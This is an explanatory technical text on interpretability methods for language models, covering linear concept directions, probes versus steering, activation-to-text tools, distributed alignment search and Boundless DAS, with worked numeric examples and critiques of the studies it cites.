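Applying several methods to the same concept shows how much the choice of method matters. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) did this for sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They used short film reviews built from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", filling both blanks with positive words or both with negative ones. They collected the residual-stream states at the adjective and computed a mean difference, a logistic probe, a first principal component and a two-cluster K-means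 direction. They also ran distributed alignment search, which, unlike the others, learns its direction from the effects of swapping activations between prompts.

| Method | Cosine with mean difference | Accuracy on extreme tokens | Answers flipped, template reviews | Answers flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.00 | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic probe | 0.99 | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
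| PCA | 0.95 | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.87 | 86% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | 0.01 | not reported | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The cosines and accuracies come from the first layer of GPT-2 small. To measure accuracy, Tigges and colleagues took the tokens from ordinary web text with the most extreme projections and used GPT-4's judgement of their sentiment as the reference. The last two columns come from a larger model, Pythia-1.4b. They give the share of swaps that reversed the model's preference between a positive and a negative answer, at the best layer for each method. The real reviews are phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

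The five methods found related directions. Even the least similar pair, K-means and distributed alignment search, had a cosine similarity of 0.73, whereas two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. Tigges and colleagues concluded that all five were noisy approximations of one direction. PCA and K-means probably did so well because the template's prompts differed in little besides sentiment. The near-perfect match between the probe and the mean difference may also be partly due to how probes learn. If the weights start at zero and the classes are balanced, the first training step points along the mean difference, and a strong penalty on the weights keeps the probe close to that direction.

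The directions had different effects despite their high cosines. Those from all four methods that don't use interventions reversed most answers on template reviews but fewer than a fifth on real ones, where distributed alignment search reversed more than half. A cosine of 0.87 is an angle of about 30 degrees, so two directions can have quite different effects outside the data used to find them. The cosines and the swaps come from different models, so the table doesn't establish how much of the gap the angle explains.

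A single direction may also not be enough to represent a concept. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a single concept vector varies with the data and with how the probe is trained. It compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event to test whether the way a text uses sentiment changes the representation in ways that a shared direction does not capture.

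### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe can decode a concept that the network never uses. Suppose everything after the invented layer uses only neuron 2. The output then depends on topic alone, but a probe on both neurons still recovers sentiment without error. In a language model, the residual stream also carries information about the words, and a probe may compute a property from that information even if no later layer does. Testing the probe on held-out examples cannot show whether the network uses the concept, so checking this requires an intervention.

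Tigges and colleagues had such evidence for sentiment. Removing the sentiment direction from the activations eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying Treebank reviews. Templeton and colleagues tested an SAE entry that was active on errors in computer code. When they set it to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they set it to minus five times the maximum, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. Both settings are well outside the range that inputs produce, so the results show that the direction can influence the output, but not how much it normally does.

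Even when the network does use a concept, the direction that detects it best may not be the best one for changing it. Drechsel and Herbold compared the two aims on 15 tasks in ten language models, with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Each training example had two possible completions that differed in the concept, such as "she" and "he" in the same sentence. For completions F and A, their simplest method averages the differences,

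d = (1/N) Σ oᵢ(Fᵢ − Aᵢ)

where oᵢ is 1 or −1 and keeps all the differences pointing the same way. The researchers applied this formula to three kinds of measurement. In the first version, F and A are activations, and d is essentially a difference of means. In the second, they are gradients of the model's loss with respect to the activation, which show how a small change in the state would affect the prediction of each word. The third uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, and the intervention edits the weights permanently.

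The detection score measured how well the direction distinguished the concept from neutral text and rival concepts. The intervention score was the average change in the probability of the target word when the researchers pushed the model towards the concept and away from it. They rejected any push that lowered a general measure of language modelling by more than 1%. Activations gave the best detection, and weight gradients gave the strongest interventions. Activation gradients had roughly twice the effect of activation differences, although both methods intervene by adding a vector to the same states. SAE entries had the weakest average effect.

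The invented layer suggests one reason for this. Suppose a later layer calculates sentiment as neuron 1 minus neuron 2. The gradient of that result is (1, −1). A step of length 1 along the gradient changes the result by 1.41, while a step of the same length along the mean difference changes it by 1. The gradient step also changes neuron 2, which carries topic. A strong intervention may therefore be less selective, and a check on general language modelling may not detect damage to one other concept.

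Part of the gradient methods' advantage may also come from where each method takes its measurements. The activations for "she" and "he" differ only once the word is in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model predicts the word. Gradients are available at that earlier position. When Drechsel and Herbold selected SAE entries from the earlier position, the average intervention score rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods. They could not test activation differences this way, because the two activations are identical before the word appears. The benefit of activation gradients also largely disappeared when they used all layers instead of choosing one. The scores cover only a single target word, not longer text.

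Detection and steering performance also differ for single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose MLP neurons by the text that activated them and by what they added to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered the models about as well as trained methods did. A high detection score is therefore a good reason to use a direction in a monitor, but it is weak evidence that the direction will control the model.

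### Putting a direction into words

An SAE entry or a singular vector has no name, unlike a mean difference, which can be named after the two groups chosen to compute it. To interpret such a direction, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and read the passages with the highest projections onto it. However, the text may contain no passage that strongly activates the direction, or the top passage may do so for an incidental reason.

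Faster ways of reading activations are now needed more urgently. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining a network's mechanisms and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the text may miss problems visible in the activations.

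Some tools translate an activation directly into words. The J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists words that the model is close to producing. It averages derivatives over many token positions to obtain one linear map per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Natural language autoencoders give longer descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. This needs no labels, but the reconstruction score depends on the second trained model, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the description is accurate.

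Activation inversion replaces the description with an example. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction v and write a text x that activates it. The reward is

score(v, x) = the largest cosine between v and h_t(x) over the tokens t of x

where h_t(x) is the state that the original, unmodified model computes at token t. Anyone can check the result by running the text through that model. On activations from unseen text, and after subtracting the average activation, a single attempt reached a cosine of 0.80 and the best of 64 reached 0.87. A search through 10 million tokens reached 0.60.

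The researchers also tried the method on 334 mean-difference directions for known concepts, a kind of direction the generator had never trained on. For each direction, a language model saw eight of the generated texts and had to pick the right concept from ten options. It succeeded for 95.8% of the directions, compared with 92.8% for natural language autoencoders, 85.3% for the J-lens and 61.4% for passages from the search.

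It did less well on SAE entries. Eight attempts activated 89% of them, but 6.5% stayed inactive through all 64 attempts. Failures were concentrated among rare entries and those that depend on position in a text. The method missed 29% of the entries related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those about a topic. The generated texts also resembled one another, which made the descriptions based on them too narrow. When another model used these descriptions to pick out text that activates an entry, it recognised 38% of the relevant passages, compared with 71% when it used descriptions based on passages from the search. For SAE entries, generated examples are therefore more useful alongside a search of real text than as a replacement for it.

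## Learning a direction by swapping parts of activations

An experimenter who finds a direction with class means, probes or sparse autoencoders then has to test it with swaps. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the swaps to find the direction. It starts with an arbitrary subspace, swaps the part of the activations that lies in it between many pairs of inputs, and compares the network's outputs with the predictions of a causal model. Gradient descent then rotates the subspace in small steps to bring the outputs closer to the predictions. Geiger and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and explained it with the two-neuron AND network, which is small enough to work through by hand.

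### The rotated AND network, step by step

The causal model has two intermediate variables, V₁ and V₂, which copy the two inputs. It outputs "true" if both are true. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0 and computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. An output above zero means "true".

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
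|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), the causal model predicts that swapping V₁ gives "true". But swapping neuron 1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, as calculated earlier, so the network outputs "false".

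Now describe the same states in axes turned by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

In the coordinates (y₁, y₂), the base state (−0.34, 0.94) becomes (0, 1), and the source state (0.60, 1.28) becomes (1, 1). Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1). Converting back to the neuron axes gives h₁ = 0.94y₁ − 0.34y₂ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.34y₁ + 0.94y₂ = 1.28. The output is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which counts as "true".

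The rotated coordinates y₁ and y₂ equal the inputs x₁ and x₂, so swapping y₁ gives the right answer for every pair. Swapping neuron 1 instead fails only on the pair above, which is one of 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so its IIA is 94%. An experimenter who tried a few random pairs would probably conclude that neuron 1 stores the first input.

### Why the search needs a loss

With two neurons, a single angle determines the direction, so one could try every angle. In 4,096 dimensions an exhaustive search is infeasible, and the alternative, gradient descent, requires a quantity that changes smoothly as the direction turns. IIA does not change smoothly, because a small turn usually leaves every answer unchanged. In the AND network, for example, IIA is 100% for any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees.

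DAS therefore minimises the cross-entropy between the network's output and the causal model's prediction:

L = −(1/|D|) · Σ log p(y* | x, swap from s)

Here y* is the output that the causal model predicts for base x and source s, and p is the probability the network assigns to y* after the swap. The loss is zero if p is 1 for every pair in D.

One direction can have a lower loss than another and still have a lower IIA. In the table below, the AND network's output is treated as the log-odds of "true", and the loss is the average over all 16 pairs. The correct answer is "true" in both swaps shown, so both outputs should be positive.

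| Angle | Output, base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | Output, base (1, 1), source (1, 0) | IIA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (neuron 1) | −0.26 | 0.42 | 94% | 0.384 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.28 | 94% | 0.377 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 | 100% | 0.384 |
| 32.5° | 0.15 | −0.22 | 88% | 0.413 |

The loss is lowest near 10 degrees, where one swap fails. This network gives "true" a probability of only 52% on (1, 1), so making other answers more confident lowers the loss more than correcting that swap does. Multiplying the output by ten makes the network more confident without changing its ordinary answers. The minimum then moves to about 16 degrees, and all 16 swaps succeed. So a direction that DAS finds can be a few degrees off even when its IIA is perfect. IIA is the score to report, since the loss also depends on confidence.

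The result also depends on the choice of pairs. If the training set contained only the swap from (1, 1) into (0, 1), the search would settle at 32.5 degrees. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the output rises past 0.08, the value the network produces on (1, 1). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes inflated effects in language models largely to cross-entropy.

### One training step

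For a layer with d neurons, a single training step looks like this:

1. Draw a base x and a source s, and run the causal model with the swap to get y*.
2. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen site, which gives the states hₓ and hₛ.
3. Rotate both states, replace the first k coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, and rotate back.
4. Run the rest of the network from the altered state and compute −log p(y*).
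5. Calculate how the loss depends on the rotation, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce it.

Training updates only the rotation, while the network's weights and the causal model's mechanisms stay frozen. Each step averages the loss over a batch of pairs.

Step 3 does not require a full d × d rotation matrix. With the first k rotated axes as the columns of R, it is the earlier swap formula with the brackets moved:

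h′ = hₓ + R(Rᵀhₛ − Rᵀhₓ)

Rᵀhₛ and Rᵀhₓ are the k coordinates of the two states, and multiplying their difference by R turns it back into a change in the neurons. *What is DAS doing?*, a set of online notes, gives a four-dimensional example in which the variable occupies the second and third coordinates. DAS rotates those two coordinates to the front, replaces the base's values with the source's, and rotates them back. Adding the source's projection onto the subspace to the base's projection onto the subspace's orthogonal complement gives the same state. The pyvene library, which many researchers use for DAS, implements the projection version.

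Rotating the k axes among themselves changes R but not RRᵀ, so the swap stays the same. DAS therefore finds a subspace, and when k is greater than 1, the individual columns of R have no meaning of their own. A subspace has k(d − k) free parameters, so a 256-dimensional subspace of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has nearly a million parameters, compared with 4,095 for a single direction.

Unlike a probe, DAS never needs the state to predict the variable's value. It sees only the output after the swap, so it ignores any information in the state that later layers don't use, unless swapping that information happens to change something they do use. The replacement values also come from the network's own run on the source. *ReFT* (2024) shows how much more an edit can do without that restriction. Its main method edits a small subspace of a frozen language model in the same way but learns the replacement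 values too:

h′ = h + R(Wh + b − Rᵀh)

Training R, W and b this way adapted language models to new tasks with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a standard method that trains small updates to the weights. Because such an edit can teach the model a task, its success is weak evidence of which variables the model was computing beforehand.

A causal model with two variables needs two subspaces. DAS learns them together as separate blocks of one rotation, and each can take its values from a different source. Because the blocks belong to one rotation, they must be perpendicular. Laird (2024) justifies this constraint in *Distributed Alignment Search* by saying the variables are independent, but a network can store independent variables along overlapping directions, as the layer with sentiment and topic did.

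### Keeping the axes perpendicular and of unit length

An ordinary gradient step would stretch and skew the columns of R. The search could then improve its score by stretching a column instead of finding a better direction. If u had length 1.1, the swap hₓ + (u·hₛ − u·hₓ)u would change the state by 1.21 times the correct amount. In the AND network, with the correct angle of 20 degrees, the output for the pair above would rise to 0.35 instead of 0.08.

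The usual solution is to let gradient descent adjust an unconstrained set of numbers and build the rotation from them. Geiger and colleagues used an implementation in the software library PyTorch. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*, it can take a skew-symmetric matrix A (one that satisfies Aᵀ = −A) and compute the matrix exponential

Q = exp(A)

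which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has zeros on its diagonal and θ and −θ off it, and exp(A) is the rotation by angle θ. Any value of θ is valid, so no gradient step can break the constraint. Alternatives are the Cayley map, which replaces the exponential with (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, and a product of Householder reflections, PyTorch's default for real matrices that aren't square.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses a simpler approach. It optimises an unconstrained d × k matrix and applies a QR decomposition before every swap, which replaces the columns with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace.

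### What the experimenter chooses

The experimenter chooses the causal model, the pairs, the layer, the token position and the subspace's dimension k, and gradient descent finds the subspace's orientation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k as well. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) lists two other methods based on DAS: MDAS, which also trains the subspace to isolate one attribute from others, and HyperDAS, in which a second network selects the location. All of these methods need a causal model to supply the training targets.

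A typical current setup needs little compute. For binary variables, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains one direction at each candidate layer and token position, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 32 and five passes through the data. Each training run in the 2023 experiments took less than ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

### Two pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to hierarchical equality, the task mentioned earlier in which a network is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether (w = x) = (y = z). Each object was a random vector, and the network had three ReLU layers of 16 or 32 neurons. Its accuracy was perfect, even on vectors that were not in its training data. The main hypothesis was that the network computes w = x and y = z separately and then compares the results.

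Geiger's tutorial *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* includes a good test pair for this hypothesis. The base is (B, B, C, D) and the source is (A, B, C, C). Each contains exactly one matching pair, so the correct answer is "false" for both. Replacing the base's left equality with the source's makes both equalities false, so the predicted output is "true". A subspace fails this test if swapping it has no effect or only copies the source's answer, since the output is then "false".

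The table gives the highest IIA at each layer across the widths and values of k that the researchers tried. Guessing would score 50%.

| Causal model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Neuron search, layer 1 | Closest neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 67% | 53% | 60% | 73% |
| Left equality only | 99% | 65% | 50% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of w | 52% | 55% | 52% | 50% | 46% |

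The perfect score came from a 16-neuron layer with k = 8, so the subspaces for the two equalities together filled the whole layer. Smaller subspaces reached 88% with one direction per equality and 97% with two. The high score for the left equality alone is consistent with the main hypothesis, because a network that stores both equalities also stores the left one.

The paper's "brute-force search" over neurons was a weaker baseline than its name suggests. For each variable, it tried only blocks of adjacent neurons, although the order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary. Searching every choice of 16 neurons out of 32 would have taken an estimated 600 million seconds, or about 19 years, whereas DAS took 502 seconds.

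For the last column, the researchers took the largest entry in the learned rotation matrix, matched its rotated axis to its neuron, set both aside and repeated until every axis had a neuron. This produced 73%, so the block search had missed better sets of neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reran the experiment and tested the neurons more fairly, adding them one at a time to minimise the same loss. The neurons still generally scored worst.

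A network can solve this task using separate neurons for each equality. Geiger's tutorial includes a network with hand-set weights whose first layer computes the differences between w and x in four neurons and those between y and z in the other four. Swapping the activations of either group gives the predicted answer on all 2,048 test pairs. The trained network could have learned a similar solution, but it spread the two equalities across its neurons instead.

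Sutter and colleagues also found this drop in the third layer when they used rotations. One explanation is that the network has already combined the two equalities into the answer by that layer, so there is no separate left equality to swap. But the drop disappeared when they replaced the rotation with a flexible nonlinear map, and such maps scored above 80% even on an untrained network.

### Entailment in BERT

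The second experiment used BERT, a 2018 language model from Google with 12 layers and states of 768 numbers. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict whether one sentence implies another, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence ending in "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation, so "not playing sitars" does not imply "not playing instruments", although a sitar is an instrument.

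The causal model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. The output is the entailment variable, reversed if there is a negation. Rotating all of BERT's token states at once would have needed about 15.4 billion parameters, so the researchers examined only the token whose final state BERT's classifier uses.

At layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA reached 100%. It was 67% at layer 7 and at most 92% at layer 11. The closest neuron-aligned solution scored 51%, no better than guessing. The paper also gives 60% for the neuron search at layer 7, but all nine of its neuron-search scores for BERT are identical to the nine for hierarchical equality. One set is probably a copying error, so the 60% in the table above is less certain than the 73%.

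### Looking inside a subspace

A subspace at layer 9 could get a perfect score for the entailment variable even if BERT hasn't computed entailment by that layer. The subspace could hold only the two words, which later layers then compare. Swapping its contents would swap both words, and therefore the relation between them.

The same problem arises with addition. Suppose a layer stores a and b along separate axes and a later layer adds them to c. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), swapping the plane that contains both axes gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the a + b model predicts. But one direction in that plane carries a alone, and swapping only that direction gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the layer had stored only the sum, no direction in the subspace would give the result of swapping a alone for every base and source.

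Geiger and colleagues tested for this by freezing the rotation they had learned for a relation and training a second rotation inside its subspace. The second rotation used a causal model whose variable is the identity of one of the inputs being compared, and the inner subspace had half as many dimensions as the outer one. If swapping activations in the inner subspace succeeds, the outer subspace contains separate representations of the inputs, and the network may not have computed the relation yet.

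In BERT, the inner swap reached an IIA of 97% to 98%. The researchers concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" holding two words. For hierarchical equality, the inner swap's IIA stayed between 50% and 51%, so they concluded that the network represents equality independently of the objects.

The equality result shows that a linear swap cannot move w's identity on its own, but it does not show that the network has discarded that identity. DAS had already failed to find the identity of w anywhere in the first layer, with a best score of 52%, so it could hardly have found it in one part of that layer. Sutter and colleagues also report signs that the network's states do encode the identity of w.

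The interpretation of the BERT result depends on the test pairs. If the base has the words "dog" and "poodle", the first doesn't entail the second. If the source has "dog" and "mammal", the first does entail the second, so swapping either the second word or the relation into the base gives an entailment. With "animal" and "mammal" as the source, swapping the word still gives an entailment, but swapping the relation doesn't, because "animal" doesn't entail "mammal". The paper's appendix describes how the researchers sampled the new words but doesn't report how many pairs give different results for the two swaps. If there were few, a subspace that stored only the relation could also have scored well.

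This test is useful whenever a variable in the causal model combines several inputs, because swapping the whole subspace gives the same result whether the network has combined those inputs or only stored them together. The sources should be chosen so that the test gives different results in these two cases.

### Seeds, unseen pairs and untrained networks

Each score in both experiments is the best of three training runs with different random starting points, measured on the training pairs. Restarting makes sense because the experiments test whether a good rotation exists, and gradient descent can get stuck in a poor one. But choosing the best run and scoring it on the same pairs biases the result upwards. At layer 9 of BERT, the two 256-dimensional subspaces together have about 197,000 free parameters, and the training set had 24,000 examples.

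*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, an independent replication, followed the published settings for BERT with three seeds and got 89%, 87% and 95%. The main finding still holds, though a typical run scores below the reported 100%.

On harder tasks, swapping learned subspaces can fail for most new pairs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to search two versions of a language model for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions. On 64 held-out problems, swapping them produced the exact predicted answer once for one version and eight times for the other. Each subspace had more than four million free parameters but only 1,024 training pairs, so the failure doesn't rule out a carry variable. It does show that even a large subspace can score poorly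 when the answer is a whole number rather than "true" or "false".

Another worry is that a sufficiently flexible search could find a working subspace in any network. Geiger and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights, which solve hierarchical equality no better than chance. They kept the input at 16 numbers and made the hidden layers progressively wider. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA began to climb once the layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input. It reached 64% at 256 times the input width, according to *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*.

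Geiger and colleagues took this as evidence that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". That conclusion fits the small networks better than the large ones. A very wide random layer computes thousands of different functions of the input, and some combination of them will happen to change the output in the required way. For a layer 256 times as wide as its input, a score of 64% would not be evidence that the network had learned the variable.

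The original BERT experiment had no such control, but the replication added one. With random weights, DAS scored between 36% and 39%. (Scores below 50% probably reflect the metric. The page measures task performance by F1, and a classifier that always gives the same answer averages an F1 of 33% on two balanced classes.) With the trained weights, DAS scored 51% when the replication shuffled the causal model's predictions among the pairs, and 50% when it used made-up binary variables unrelated to the text. So DAS could not fit an arbitrary target in BERT. None of these controls used a wrong causal model that resembles the right one, such as one that stores two words instead of their relation.

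## Choosing the layer, the token and the number of dimensions

DAS learns the orientation of a subspace, but the experimenter has to choose the layer, the token position and the number of dimensions to swap. In a model with 32 layers, trying every combination of ten token positions, five subspace sizes and three random seeds at each layer would take 4,800 training runs.

### Sweeping over layers and tokens

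A sweep trains a separate subspace at each combination of layer and token position and maps the scores. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers every layer and position in its sentence templates. *MIB* saves work by testing every layer at only a few hand-picked tokens, such as the last token of the prompt.

The shape of the map depends on how information moves through a transformer. A variable can't appear at a token before the model has processed the inputs that determine it. Suppose a model has computed a comparison at its fifth token by layer 10, and attention heads in layer 15 copy it to the last token. Swapping at the fifth token then works from layer 10 to layer 14, and swapping at the last token works from layer 15 onwards. At layer 20 a probe may still find the comparison at the fifth token, but a swap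 there comes too late to change the answer, so a low score doesn't show that the information is absent.

High scores can mislead too. At the last token of the last layer, the state contains little besides the coming answer, so *MIB* calls the success of whole-state patching there "logically guaranteed" when the variable is the answer itself. Elsewhere, whole-state patching can miss a variable that DAS finds. In multiple-choice questions, for example, one state may hold both the position of the right option (third) and its letter (C), and swapping the whole state changes both. DAS isolated the position in the middle layers, first at the token of the correct letter and then at the last token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found sites where DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant one. This is more worrying, and a high DAS score at such a site needs further tests.

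A map should also show whether the swap leaves other attributes unchanged. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark built on facts about entities such as cities, tests whether a swap can change a city's country without changing its language. MDAS, a variant of DAS trained both to change the intended attribute and to preserve the others, could make the intended change fairly reliably from layer 8. But its score for preserving the other attributes was only 0.5 at layer 8, and rose to 0.8 at layer 16. Subspaces from early layers also failed on entities that were not in the training data.

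Choosing a site because one causal model scores best there can bias a comparison against other causal models. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Their favoured causal model has one variable for the difference between the numerals and another for the difference between the units. In Qwen3-4B, its scores peaked around the last token of the second unit, the first position at which Qwen has read both quantities. The researchers then compared several causal models at that token, and theirs scored highest at every layer they reported. One of the others represents each quantity on a common scale. Qwen could compute the first quantity's size as soon as it has read the first unit, so the best site for that variable may be earlier. A fairer comparison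 would search for the best site separately for each causal model and compare their peak scores.

### Too few dimensions, or too many

If k is too small, a swap moves only part of the variable. For example, a network might store the day of the week as a position on a circle, with the base day at (1, 0) and the source day at (0, 1). Swapping only the first coordinate gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every day. Swapping both gives (0, 1), the source day.

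If k is too large, the swap also transfers other variables. The invented layer has only two dimensions, with a + b stored along one axis and c along the other. For the earlier pair of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7), swapping both dimensions gives 16, the answer for the source, instead of 12. Training discourages this only if the pairs include sources whose c differs from the base's. A larger subspace also has more parameters, which makes overfitting easier, and more room to hold the inputs separately before the network has combined them.

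The right number of dimensions depends on the variable. *MIB* uses 16 dimensions for the position of the right answer and for the carry digit in addition. It uses half the residual stream (2,048 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B) for the answer token, because token embeddings occupy many dimensions, and an eighth of the stream (512 dimensions in the same model) for attributes of cities.

Increasing k does not always help. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried seven values from 1 to 32 when looking for a representation of whether a language model's answer is correct. In GPT-2 the AUC (the chance that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one) was 0.751 with one dimension, 0.762 with five and 0.735 with 32. These differences are small, and the swaps were tested by whether they flipped a classifier trained on stored activations, not by whether they changed the model's own output. The results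 show how few dimensions are enough to separate the examples, but they don't establish how many the model uses.

Causal models that are being compared should have the same total number of dimensions. Sasaki and colleagues gave each causal model 1,024 dimensions, so a model with two variables got 512 per variable and one with four got 256. The results followed the same pattern with totals of 256, 512 and 2,048.

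### Learning the width with Boundless DAS

Gradient descent can't adjust k directly, because k is a whole number. Boundless DAS, which *Interpretability at Scale* introduced in 2023, replaces the sharp edge of the subspace with a gradual one. It numbers the rotated coordinates from 1 to d and gives each variable a start b and an end b′ on that scale. Coordinate i then gets the weight

M(i) = sigmoid((i − b)/β) · sigmoid((b′ − i)/β)

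where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The temperature β sets how gradual the edges are. For a variable with b = 0 and b′ = 200, the weights are:

| Temperature β | Coordinate 100 | Coordinate 190 | Coordinate 210 | Coordinate 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After rotating the base and source states, a training step mixes them coordinate by coordinate instead of swapping the first k coordinates as ordinary DAS does. Coordinate i becomes (1 − M(i)) times the base's value plus M(i) times the source's. After computing the loss, the step updates the boundaries as well as the rotation, which is the only part ordinary DAS trains, and then lowers β slightly.

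In the 2023 study, the temperature β fell from 50 to 0.1 during training. At a high temperature, moving a boundary changes the weights of many coordinates, so the loss indicates whether the subspace should grow or shrink. At 0.1, moving a boundary changes almost no weights, and the width of the subspace settles. For the final test, the method has to set every weight to 0 or 1, because a mixture of two states may have effects that neither state would have. The intervention is then an ordinary swap of a k-dimensional subspace.

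This removes the search over k. For a state with 1,024 coordinates, Boundless DAS needs one run, while an exhaustive search with ordinary DAS would need 1,024. Each run takes more compute, however, because Boundless DAS trains a full d × d rotation. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, that rotation has 16.8 million numbers, while ordinary DAS can learn just k vectors, or 65,536 numbers for k = 16. Boundless DAS still requires a sweep over layers and tokens.

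The learned width isn't necessarily the smallest that works. The loss given in the 2023 paper contains only cross-entropy, which doesn't directly reward a narrow subspace. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds a penalty on the width. For a variable that distinguishes inputs from different frequency bands, the paper reports perfect IIA with about 29 of 512 dimensions in Pythia-70m and about 12 of 2,048 in Pythia-1.4b.

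### Does the price lie between two bounds?

*Interpretability at Scale* tested the method on Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained an instruction to say yes only if an item "costs between" two amounts, such as 2.50 and 7.50 dollars, followed by a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly. Few open models could do even this much in 2023. The paper's researchers had tested several others on problems in mathematics, logic and code and found little that those models could do well.

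Four causal models solve the task. The table shows what each predicts for one test pair. The base input has a price of 1.50 and bounds of 2.50 and 7.50. The source input has a price of 9.50 and bounds of 3.50 and 8.50.

| Causal model | Variable to swap | Prediction for the pair | IIA with a random rotation | Peak IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower bound? | Yes | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
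| Both boundaries | The same check, and whether the price is below the upper bound | Yes, if the lower check is swapped | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | Midpoint between the bounds | No | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket | The two bounds together | No | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The correct answer to both prompts is "no", but the boundary models predict "yes" because 9.50 is above its lower bound and 1.50 is below its upper bound. Under the midpoint model, the base price is 4.50 away from the source's midpoint of 6.00, which exceeds the base's maximum distance of 2.50.

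The two boundary models scored far above their floors, while the other two exceeded theirs by only 0.10 and 0.12. As in the equality task, a high score for the left check alone is consistent with a network that performs both checks. Learning two variables at once is harder than learning one, which may explain the gap between 0.90 and 0.86. Both scores are slightly higher than Alpaca's accuracy, which the researchers attribute to swaps that happen to put the network in a better state.

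The sweep covered every fifth layer from 0 to 30 and every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The boundary checks scored high around layer 10, a few tokens after that first digit. The scores dropped sharply at the next four tokens and were high again at the last token in later layers. One would expect this pattern if attention copies the result of the checks to the last token, where the model produces its answer.

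However, the choice of sites may have favoured the boundary models. The midpoint and the bracket depend only on the bounds, which appear before the price in the prompt. Alpaca could have stored either variable at an earlier token and retrieved it through attention when it reached the price. The low scores are therefore evidence against the midpoint and bracket models only at the tested sites.

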